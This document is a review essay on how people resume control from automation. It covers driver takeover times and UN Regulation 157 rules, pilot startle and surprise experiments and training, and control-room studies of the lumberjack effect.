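In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues examined what happens after the driver takes over. In their simulator, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. From about ten seconds after the switch, drivers steered more steadily if it had come at a regular, predictable time. But in both conditions they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

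The 2024 study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found a much shorter time. It combined 704 takeovers from two experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers, on a simulated city route. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone until the car asked them to take over, usually with five seconds' warning, for crosswalks, a complicated junction, a school area and the final parking. The researchers divided the time after each takeover into short windows and counted a measure as stable once its value no longer differed significantly from its value in any later window.

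| Measure | Time after takeover until stable |
|---|---|
| Braking, and share of time looking away from the road | About 2 s |
| Pupil size | About 6 s |
| Steering | About 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |

Stress took longer to subside than any of these. The drivers slowed down and then accelerated again, so their speed would have wrongly looked stable in a reading taken after two seconds, when they had only finished braking.

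Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 8 and 40 seconds. The researchers in 2024 followed each takeover for at most 17 seconds, so they could not have detected a change that took half a minute. They also compared each driver's steering with that driver's steering a few seconds later, rather than with ordinary manual driving, so someone driving steadily but rather badly would count as stable. Some of the early steering may not have been a sign of difficulty, since several takeovers required the driver to change lanes or park.

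Most other experiments cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* suggest that drivers need more than ten seconds to resume control. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt in full control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. Riahi Samani and Mishra found that the probability of unsafe driving did not fall significantly until 20 seconds after the request to take over. Zhang and colleagues observed that, for over five minutes, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane. Eight seconds therefore seems to be a lower bound for steadier steering, and some drivers are still far from driving normally by then.

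### What makes a takeover faster or slower

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that affect takeover time. Many occur together. For example, a takeover on a busy road is also likely to be more urgent. Experiments seldom vary more than two or three of these factors, so it is easy to overinterpret differences between experiments.

Drivers regain control more slowly when they have been holding a device or doing a visually demanding task, according to the meta-analyses summarised in *Highly automated driving*. In an experiment described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Choi and colleagues found that a mentally demanding task delayed the lane change that drivers needed to make, while a visual task made their steering less steady afterwards.

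Some experiments find hardly any effect on the first response. Wan and colleagues gave drivers five seconds to take over and compared watching videos with reading news and sending messages. The two activities led to different eye movements before the request, but the drivers pressed the takeover button about equally fast. Because both groups were busy with a screen, the experiment does not show how either compares with drivers watching the road. The drivers also faced no hazard, only a motorway exit or an empty road.

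Findings on the effect of time spent in automated driving are also mixed. Feldhütter and colleagues found no difference in takeover performance between 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving, though drivers were slower to look at the road after 20 minutes. Bourrelly and colleagues found poorer performance after longer automated drives, possibly because of fatigue.

In the meta-analyses, age explains only a small part of the variation in how long drivers take to resume control. Some experiments find that older drivers take longer, while others find no difference. But older drivers may want more time even if they do not need it to make a first input. In one experiment in the 2026 review, elderly drivers preferred having 45 seconds to take over rather than 15. Findings on gender conflict, so there is little reason to design for it.

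Traffic makes takeovers harder because the driver has more to check before moving. Drivers usually respond faster when a takeover is urgent, but they may respond less well. In the simulator experiment by Azimi and colleagues, drivers took longer to get past a pedestrian who walked into the road than past a crashed car, and their manoeuvres varied more. The timing ran from the driver's first input until the hazard was cleared, so it doesn't measure how quickly drivers responded to the takeover request. Unlike a crashed car, a pedestrian may step back or keep walking, so the driver has to wait or guess.

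The type of alert mainly affects the speed of the first response. Research cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that beeps produce the fastest reactions, while vibration and ambient light can reduce effort and improve situation awareness. Most researchers recommend combining several signals. In a large meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues reported shorter times with sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone. *Highly automated driving* cites this meta-analysis as showing faster responses to visual alerts, apparently by mistake.

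Adding information to an alert does not always help. Complicated vibration patterns generally do not improve takeovers and may add to the driver's mental load, but a recommended steering direction made drivers faster and safer in an experiment by Wu and colleagues. An urgent tone can also slow drivers down. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which drivers on straight roads responded quickly to urgent alerts, but drivers on bends responded more slowly to urgent alerts than to calm ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to grab the wheel in the middle of a curve.

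### Too little time and too much

When the time budget is too short, drivers act before they know what they should do. In an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues, also cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, people reacted fastest when they had three seconds' warning, but most safely and with the least effort when they had seven. Liang and colleagues likewise report that short time budgets lead to overreactions, such as hard braking, which can endanger the cars behind. Warning drivers later could therefore shorten a carmaker's average takeover time while making its cars more dangerous.

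Experiments with distracted drivers now commonly give them seven seconds to take control, but Liang and colleagues cite two studies that question whether this is enough. In one, drivers given seven seconds still had poor situation awareness. The other concluded that seven seconds may not meet most drivers' needs in real takeovers. Researchers recommend anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because their goals differ. Some want to prevent collisions, others want an efficient takeover, and others ask what drivers find comfortable. One team considered seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

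If a request to take over comes long before the driver can see a reason for it, the driver may take it for a false alarm and carry on reading. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then decline slowly. Nobody has yet measured the whole curve, so they recommend simulator experiments with budgets from very short to excessively long.

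The first half of the curve is well supported, the second half much less so. In their account, safety stops improving after a certain point but stays high, and the overall outcome falls mostly because the takeover becomes inefficient or annoying. Annoyance matters if it makes drivers ignore requests, but waiting ten seconds for a roadworks sign to appear is a much smaller problem than having to change lanes in three. Tan and Zhang, cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found the best situation awareness with time budgets of 16 to 30 seconds. When a limit is predictable well in advance, as at a motorway exit, there is a good case for erring on the side of a longer budget.

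### What the UN rules require

Regulators have dealt with this variation through rules for production cars. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

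The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. While it lasts, any built-in display that the driver was using for something other than driving must switch off. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which means reducing the danger by itself, normally by slowing to a stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before beginning this manoeuvre. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, it must make the request early enough that it can still stop before getting there.

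Ten seconds is longer than most simulator experiments give drivers, and it would be enough for nearly everyone to make a first input. Judging by the experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, it is roughly enough to work out where the other cars are, but not how fast they are moving. It is not enough to regain steady control. A driver who responds after 2.7 seconds and needs another eight to settle the steering takes more than ten seconds, and the drivers studied by Merat, Jamson and colleagues would have needed far longer.

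A slow driver is much better protected under the regulation than the simulator results imply. In the experiments, the time budget usually ends at an obstacle, whereas under the regulation it ends with the car stopping itself. The regulation also requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, for as long as it is active.

The ten-second minimum protects hasty drivers less, because they can override the system at any moment. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds gives up the remaining eight when they understand the traffic least. A longer minimum would not help this driver. It would probably help more if the car kept supporting the steering and braking for a while after the driver's first input, or advised the driver to look around before taking the wheel.

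International rules are also moving beyond lane keeping. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The fallback requirements, which cover what a vehicle should do when it cannot continue, changed between the advance copy of April 2026 and the final version in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations.

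### Predict the driver or stop the car

Since no fixed budget suits everyone, Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive one in their 2026 review:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

The car would estimate how long the driver needs in the current situation and add a margin for carrying out the manoeuvre and for errors in the estimate. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in earlier studies with the takeover times measured in them. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets left another 6.00 seconds. This margin was more than twice the takeover time, which fits the evidence that the first input is a small part of taking back control.

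The car could make the prediction by using cameras to check where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free, and combining this with information about the traffic. Liang and colleagues consider these signals ready for use, but treat heart rate and similar measures as optional because they are noisy. Gaspar and colleagues suggest also using the driver's record, so that someone who had trouble settling after earlier takeovers would get more time at the next one.

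In two simulator experiments on rural and urban roads, Gomaa and colleagues compared time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, then two positions for the visual warning. For harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, they recommend longer budgets, with the warning projected into the driver's line of sight. For hazardous events in simple surroundings, they recommend shorter budgets and a warning on the central display. The second recommendation needs care because, although a short budget may suit a driver who can see at once what is wrong, a misjudged prediction does the most harm when there is a hazard. The experiment on timing had 37 drivers and the one on displays had 29, too few to learn much about the slowest drivers.

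Predicting takeover time is also difficult because drivers take longer when they have more time, so their takeover time depends partly on the budget the car gives them. This is manageable if the model is trained on takeovers with many different budgets, but one trained only on seven-second requests may predict poorly for fifteen-second ones. The rare slow responses matter most for safety, but they are also the hardest to predict because there are few examples to learn from.

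An adaptive budget also can't give the driver more time than is available. In *Highly automated driving*, the car detected the obstacle eight seconds before reaching it. Even if it had correctly predicted that the driver who was reading needed fifteen, it could only have gained some of the missing seven seconds by slowing down. Adaptive budgets are therefore most useful for exits, mapped roadworks and other limits that the car can detect well in advance.

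For the remaining cases, some researchers would have the car stop automatically without issuing a takeover request. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites Butmee and colleagues and Pipkorn and colleagues, who recommended this after finding that drivers could hardly stabilise the car at all in some situations. Gruden and colleagues had seen drivers who formally took over by pressing the brake pedal but then did nothing else to prevent a collision, so the request had transferred control from a machine that could still brake to a person who was not ready to steer.

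Stopping has risks too. A car that stops in its lane on a motorway becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it, and Regulation 157 lists the car's own lane as a possible stopping area, along with the hard shoulder and emergency refuges. An automatic stop also needs working sensors and brakes. If a failure in one of these caused the handback, the car may be no better able to stop safely than the driver is to take over. Drivers would also soon learn to switch the automation off if it often stopped unnecessarily.

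These objections are strong where the car would stop often or in fast traffic, and weaker where it has a clear hard shoulder and only a few seconds' warning. The choice depends mostly on whether the car can stop safely at that spot, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a particular driver's alertness. If it can, it seems better for the car to start slowing down at once and let the driver take over during the manoeuvre than to wait ten seconds for the driver to respond. The driver can then resume control without a deadline, as in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, where taking 20 seconds did no harm.

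## Experiments on startle, stress and emotion at the moment of takeover

In the driving experiments, a takeover usually began with a beep, and the task was fairly obvious. A pilot may have to take over after a loud bang, a sudden lurch or a warning that makes no sense, and the pilot's reaction can make the event harder to handle. Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from pilots in flight simulators.

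Surprise appears to be much more common in aviation than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* describes a search of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incident reports, that found 4,361 reports mentioning surprise and 583 mentioning startle. These counts of mentions don't show how often either reaction caused harm, and most surprises don't affect the outcome of the flight.

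### From reflex to stress

The startle reflex begins within about 100 milliseconds of a sudden, intense stimulus. The eyes blink, the shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers flex, as Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. These movements are involuntary, so a pilot holding the controls could move them before knowing what has happened.

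The amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, then makes a fast, rough assessment of the threat, while the cortex takes around half a second to analyse the event properly. The reaction fades quickly if the cortex finds no threat, but if the threat persists, the body releases adrenaline and cortisol, and breathing, heart rate and blood pressure rise. Under this stress, attention narrows towards the threat. People also have less working memory, the information they can hold in mind and use, so they find it harder to compare instruments or remember the next step of a procedure.

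The narrative review reports that the disruption lasts about 3 seconds for simple movements, up to 10 seconds for complex ones, and 30 to 60 seconds for processing information. If the figure for complex movements applied to drivers, a severe startle could disrupt their movements for the whole ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 gives them. But an ordinary takeover alert is much less frightening than an emergency in an aircraft, so most drivers would probably recover sooner.

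Surprise does not involve a comparable reflex. The absence of an expected event can surprise people but cannot startle them, as when a pilot waits for the landing gear to lock and hears nothing. A bang can startle people even when they know it is coming. Surprise lasts longer the more an event differs from what the person expected, because they have to find a new explanation for it.

The bodily signs of startle and surprise overlap, and sources disagree about them. According to the narrative review, surprise can raise the heart rate, but *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) lists a slowing heart rate among the signs of surprise, along with wider pupils and higher skin conductance. Both may be right if the heart slows briefly and then speeds up when the person becomes stressed. A faster heartbeat is weak evidence for either reaction.

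### The Delft experiment

Chen and colleagues tested how much spare mental capacity pilots have when they are startled or surprised. Twenty-six professional pilots, 14 of them captains, each flew eight short flights alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft at Delft University of Technology. On each flight, they flew a circuit around a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and landed.

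At some point in each flight, the pilots heard a spoken number from 0 to 9 every 2.5 seconds. They clicked a button once if the number was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers had told them to put flying first, so slow or wrong answers suggest that flying took up more of their capacity. The main measurement covered the ten numbers in the 28 seconds after the event, and the researchers subtracted the pilots' results from doing the same task on the runway. On some flights they also played the numbers at uneventful moments, so that the pilots would not learn to expect trouble whenever the voice began.

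After each flight, the pilots rated their agreement with six statements about startle, such as that the event had made them physically flinch, and five about surprise. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each additional point on the startle scale. Surprise had no separate effect on speed, and accuracy did not change significantly with either rating.

The effect of startle is real but small. The scale's full four-point range would correspond to only about 0.2 seconds. Startle explained less than 3% of the variation in speed that remained after allowing for differences between flights and between pilots. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the pilots gave their ratings afterwards, and someone who had struggled might remember the event as more startling.

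The type of event made a larger difference. The table compares each flight with a normal take-off, after allowing for the pilots' ratings and their individual differences.

| Event | Did the pilot have to correct the aircraft's motion? | Response time compared with a normal take-off |
|---|---|---|
| One engine fails in the climb | Yes | 257 ms slower |
| Heavy cargo slides towards the tail, with a loud scraping noise | Yes | 137 ms slower |
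| One wing flap stays up | Yes | 131 ms slower |
| A false stall alarm sounds continuously | No | No significant difference |
| The main flight display goes black | No | No significant difference |
| Lightning strikes, with a flash and thunder | No | 107 ms faster |
| Normal landing | No | 45 ms faster |

The engine failure also reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. In the three flights where pilots had to correct the aircraft's motion, their answers stayed slower and more variable throughout the 28 seconds. After the lightning and the blank display, pilots recovered quickly.

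The model had already adjusted for the slowing associated with startle, and a take-off is probably busier than a flight that starts in the air. The result for lightning therefore does not mean that lightning improved the pilots' thinking.

The experiment can't show that correcting the aircraft by hand caused the long disruption, because every pilot had to do so in the same three flights and only in those. The researchers therefore could not separate the effect of the manual work from the effects of other features of those flights, such as how unfamiliar the fault was. A better test would use the same engine failure twice, once with the pilot correcting the motion and once with an autopilot doing it. This confound affects the startle result less, because pilots differed in how startled they were by the same event.

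The reaction times may also understate the worst disruption. The researchers averaged the times for correct answers only, so a pilot who stopped answering did not count as slow. On two flights, one with an engine failure and one with a cargo shift, the pilot gave too few correct answers for the researchers to calculate a time.

Surprise may matter more than the main result suggests. Pilots tended to respond more slowly on the more surprising flights, but those flights were also more startling, and with only eight flights it is hard to separate the effects of surprise and startle. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events were too simple to demand much rethinking. A pilot whose display goes black knows at once what has failed, even without knowing why.

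### When a startling sound does little harm

A laboratory experiment produced almost the opposite result. Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025), in *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, gave 34 people a series of sums. In the easy version they judged whether each sum was correct, and in the hard version whether its result matched the one from two sums earlier. The researchers played startling sounds and control sounds during the task, then measured performance by combining speed and accuracy over the three sums after each sound.

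People did slightly better on the hard version after startling sounds than after control sounds, but there was no difference on the easy version. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the sounds caused moderate stress, which made people try harder. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants how the sounds felt, and only 22 of the 34 showed visible signs of startle or surprise after at least one sound. Participants also heard each startling sound six times, so the later repetitions may have had much less effect.

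Sehlström, Ljungberg and colleagues (2022), in *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, found that loud noise slowed people slightly in a simpler task. Thirty-eight people pressed keys to show which of four squares contained a cross, and 12 loud bursts of noise interrupted them over 900 trials. Their hearts sped up by about 15 beats a minute at the peak. They responded to the first cross after a burst at roughly their usual speed, but to the second about 6 to 33 milliseconds more slowly, depending on the stage of the experiment. Neither neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, nor the strength of the bodily reaction predicted who slowed down.

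These results are easier to reconcile if the threat that follows the noise is what matters. A person at a desk can dismiss a harmless burst of noise and return to the task, possibly with more effort, but someone whose aircraft has just pitched up violently still has a problem after the noise stops. Chen and colleagues explain the difference between their result and the laboratory one in much the same way.

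### Pilots who know the drill

Other experiments tested whether pilots could still carry out a familiar procedure when an emergency surprised them. Casner, Geven and Williams found that pilots coped well with emergencies in their usual training context but not with unfamiliar versions. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 participants were active Boeing 747 pilots and responded correctly to the familiar versions.

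Geven concluded that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, a step that ordinary drills leave out. Landman and colleagues point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the unfamiliar versions had surprised the pilots, so some of the difficulty might have come from those versions being harder.

Landman and colleagues used the same stall in both conditions, which avoids this objection. The table shows how many of their 20 pilots met each requirement of the recovery procedure.

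| Requirement | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push enough to deal with the stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

No pilot met more requirements in the surprise condition. Six did equally well in both conditions, while five missed three more requirements when surprised. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though the distraction in the surprise condition probably caused part of this delay.

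The pilots were more surprised than startled. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4, and their ratings of startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Their anxiety did not rise significantly, and their heart rate went up by about 14 beats a minute whether or not they expected the stall. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task ahead and had to switch.

This does not necessarily contradict the Delft result that surprise had no separate effect, because the two experiments measured different things. Landman and colleagues measured whether pilots chose the right actions in the right order, which depends on understanding the event. Chen and colleagues measured how fast pilots sorted spoken numbers, a task that doesn't require that understanding. Surprise may therefore delay or misdirect a person's actions without making the person slower at an unrelated task.

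The pilots' mistakes also had limited consequences. They lost an average of only 186 feet more altitude when surprised, and all of them recovered the aircraft. Many did not follow the whole procedure even when they expected the stall. A missed step is a warning sign, but it does not always make a crash likely.

Individual responses again vary widely around the average. In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, Martin and colleagues found considerable cognitive impairment in about a third of the participants, who were tested in a Boeing 737 simulator. Landman and colleagues note that the pilots did not have to respond to the surprising event itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a startle can badly disrupt some people than that they would mishandle its cause.

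Surprise can also develop slowly. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) studied ten two-person crews in a simulated Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Their study ran alongside Man4Gen, a European project on how crews switch from monitoring reliable systems to making decisions themselves. They list Air France Flight 447 among the accidents that showed the problem.

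The aircraft was leaking 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second, but failures in the automatic fuel management hid the leak. The crews had to find it by working through the displays and checklists, and each session lasted 50 to 75 minutes. The researchers projected that the best crew would have landed with about 4,470 kilograms of fuel, while the worst would have been 500 kilograms short and run out before landing.

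Some crews waited for further warnings or hesitated to take over from the failing system. Others followed checklists they believed would resolve the problem, but this changed the aircraft's configuration and made the problem harder to understand. Crews did better when they checked each other's actions and compared what they expected with other sources of information. Mohrmann and colleagues inferred which behaviours mattered by comparing better crews with worse ones, but they had only ten crews and could easily have mistaken a coincidence for a cause.

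### Alarms, vibration and fixed attention

The false stall alarm in the Delft experiment suggests that a warning can itself be a burden. After a simulated bird hit a sensor, the pilots had to fly the circuit with a continuous alarm and a stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column. They did not have to correct anything, yet their answers to the numbers seemed to suffer for almost as long as after the engine failure. The researchers suspect that the persistent sound was the cause, but the drop in performance is only a pattern in the averages, and the difference from a normal take-off was not statistically significant.

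A simpler explanation may be that the alarm masked some of the spoken numbers the pilots had to hear, and that the vibration made it harder to click the button precisely. Neither would mean that the pilots were thinking more slowly, but the alarm would also make it harder for a pilot to hear a colleague or air traffic control. Thunder was also loud, but its effect faded quickly, so a warning's duration may matter as much as its loudness.

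A louder alarm can also speed up some actions and slow down others. Sehlström and colleagues describe StartReact, in which a startling sound triggers a movement the person has already prepared, making it faster. This works when there is one signal and one response. Someone taking over a car or an aircraft has to choose between responses, so a startling sound is more likely to slow them down. A louder alert might therefore bring a driver's hands to the wheel sooner without helping the driver decide where to steer.

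People may not notice even a loud alarm. Schwartz and colleagues note that demanding tasks can interfere with the processing of sounds, including potentially threatening ones, an effect researchers call inattentional deafness. If a person is already overloaded, reducing their workload would probably help more than adding another alarm.

Under stress, people can fixate on one display or on their memory of it. In some of the sessions run by Mohrmann and colleagues, pilots swore, held on to a wrong memory of what a display had shown, and stuck to a wrong diagnosis. According to the narrative review, surprise draws attention to the most noticeable information, which may not be the most important. A flashing warning about a failed computer can keep a crew busy while fuel runs low. Letting people silence or dim a warning once they have dealt with it would make sense, as long as the warning returns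 if the danger does.

### Emotion in driver takeovers

There is much less evidence about drivers' emotions during a takeover than about their reaction times. Du and colleagues (2020) used film clips to change the mood of 32 drivers in a simulator before asking them to take over. Drivers in a positive mood took over more smoothly, with lower peak acceleration, but high arousal did not make drivers respond faster.

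However, a mood brought on by a film differs from fear caused by the takeover itself. A cheerful driver may handle a gentle takeover request well and still freeze when a lorry appears ahead. Researchers could test this by varying both the driver's mood beforehand and how threatening the hazard is.

The pilot results give only a rough idea of how far a car would travel during a startled driver's delay. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 1.5 metres in 49 milliseconds and nearly 8 metres in 257. These delays are small compared with a time budget of eight seconds, though 8 metres can separate a near miss from a crash. They were measured in a task with numbers, so they do not show how much later a startled driver would brake. If drivers react like the pilots in the unexpected stall, choosing the wrong action is probably a greater danger than acting slightly late.

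### Training people to recover

Several training methods try to give pilots something simple to do while the startle passes. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a set of callouts called PPLA. Pilots bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, analyse what is wrong and then decide what to do. They learned this in a briefing and one hour of simulator practice. The order fits the evidence well because it puts a few drilled actions first and leaves the thinking until the pilot is more capable of it.

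*Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, a report from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports that pilots who had learned a recovery technique were better at gathering information and assessing the situation after unexpected events. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone, and it fitted into the time airlines already set aside for regular training. The study used ratings of the pilots' behaviour, which measure skill reasonably well but cannot show whether the training prevents accidents.

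Pilots also seem to like these methods. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, interviewed ten airline pilots who had learned one. The pilots found it useful and reported benefits such as less stress when they used it. Ten interviews can show that a method is acceptable to its users, but feeling calmer does not always lead to better decisions.

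Training can also let people experience more of what goes wrong. Landman (2023) compared two ways of practising stalls in a moving simulator. One group brought on the stall themselves and felt it develop, while the other started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall somewhat better, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Landman concludes that experiencing the whole stall helps, even though it means practising something the procedure forbids. The results are mixed, so the experiment needs repeating.

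Casner advised varying the emergencies and sometimes surprising pilots, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies that support including unexpected events in training. They also found that pilots with more flying hours slowed down less after the events. Experience may explain this, but older pilots also slowed down less, and age and flying hours are hard to separate. An airline that repeats the same drill every year can expect good scores on that drill but will learn little about how its pilots would respond to anything else.

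### What a simulator cannot reproduce

Chen and colleagues accept that their pilots, who knew they were in no danger, were probably less startled than they would be in a real emergency. Sehlström and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to frighten people that much, so researchers can't fix this by making the threat real. The experiments may therefore underestimate the effects of startle, and a method that calms pilots in a simulator may not be enough in a real emergency.

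Some researchers mislead volunteers so they won't expect trouble. Landman and colleagues made up a second part of their experiment, and Mohrmann and colleagues invited crews to an "observation study". These deceptions work for a session, but they can't reproduce how a thousand uneventful flights shape what a pilot expects from the next one.

A simulator fixed to the ground cannot keep accelerating as an aircraft does, so it reproduces some bodily sensations poorly. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (2026), two pilots said that demonstrations of visual illusions were better than attempts to imitate bodily sensations. Another estimated that simulators recreated a bodily illusion convincingly only 10 to 15% of the time. Landman and colleagues did not use their simulator's centrifuge to reproduce sustained acceleration, so their pilots recovered from the stall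 without feeling the full force of the manoeuvre.

The Delft pilots also flew alone, whereas an airline pilot has a colleague who may notice a missed alarm or share the confusion. Sessions last a few hours at most, so these experiments can't show whether a frightening takeover leaves someone distressed weeks later.

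## Control-room and traffic-control experiments: supervisors catching up after a failure

A driver who hears a takeover request knows which car to control, but someone supervising a dozen aircraft or a whole chemical plant first has to find the problem and then work out what changed while they were looking elsewhere. For example, a half-full tank could be steady or could have been draining since the operator last checked.

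People are bad at noticing changes, even large ones, a failure psychologists call change blindness. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) cites evidence that people also greatly overestimate their ability to detect changes. In work by Squire and Parasuraman on supervising several robots, people took longer to return to a task when the automation did more of it. A NASA presentation distinguishes failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong.

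Supervisors can miss the handback itself. In *Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control*, Hunger and Theis (2025) showed seven air traffic controllers a mock-up of a digital controller that shares the airspace with a person and returns flights it cannot manage. Some of the controllers had to study the display closely before they noticed that a flight had come back. Yet on average the group rated the system as supportive and easy to use.

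All seven controllers expected the software to return a flight in an emergency, or when it could not resolve a conflict between aircraft. A controller would therefore receive the flight when it was hardest to handle, and the controllers wanted the display to show why it had been returned. These are opinions about short scenarios in which the researchers had allocated the flights beforehand, so they do not show how often a working controller would fail to notice that a flight had been returned.

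### Losing an expert system

Endsley and Kiris published the classic experiment on taking over after a system fails in 1995. Volunteers chose between routes in a navigation task, with varying amounts of help from an expert system (software that applies a specialist's rules). At the lowest level of automation, people decided alone. At the intermediate levels, the system recommended a route, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. At the highest level, it decided by itself. Then the system failed, and everyone had to choose without it.

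People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Awareness fell most under full automation and less when people kept some control over the choice. They could still perceive the facts but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

The volunteers had no other task to distract them, and their workload did not rise or fall consistently with the level of automation, so neither divided attention nor overload explains the result very well. This makes the paper's explanation more convincing. It also fits the familiar finding that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they were given. But the link between awareness and decision time is a correlation, and the routes on the screen did not become more dangerous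 while the volunteers were deciding.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much a machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with alarms. An alarm that identifies a specific critical situation has a higher degree of automation than a general warning that something is wrong. A system that also advises the operator how to respond has an even higher degree.

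The psychologist Christopher Wickens coined the term "lumberjack effect" for the idea that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and does more harm when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. In 2014, he and three colleagues, led by Linda Onnasch, tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A correlation of +1 means that the measure always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means that it always fell, and 0 means that it showed no consistent direction.

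| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

The benefit during normal operation is much better established than the harm after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The results for resumed performance and situation awareness were significant in those tests, but neither would reach the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The ranking method also ignores the size of effects, so an experiment with two conditions scores +1 or −1 for any statistically significant difference, however small.

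The team found a much stronger correlation with performance after a failure, −0.90, in experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris, whose volunteers lost awareness when the machine chose for them. However, the figure appears to come from only two experiments, both involving Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, another member of the team. That is weak evidence for a general design rule, though it justifies repeating the experiments with other tasks and other researchers.

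Most of the volunteers in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a critique by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the best description of the design. Eight crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. While they worked, a valve failed to close.

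Crews with more automation handled the failure about as well as those with less, and scored better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. They had already been sceptical in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), which described "four studies on the road to disillusionment" and listed simulator experiments going back to 1997.

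Wickens and colleagues object mainly that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to manage without the system or catch its mistakes. A good aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. The objection is strong because the procedure system never handed its task back to the crews, so the experiment is better evidence about how an aid affects fault management than about takeovers.

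They also question how Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness. Operators had to judge how important different readings were, which depends partly on general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In their own ratings, the crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' performance had not changed. That is defensible, since people can feel detached and still cope, but the ratings are evidence against the claim that more automation has no drawbacks.

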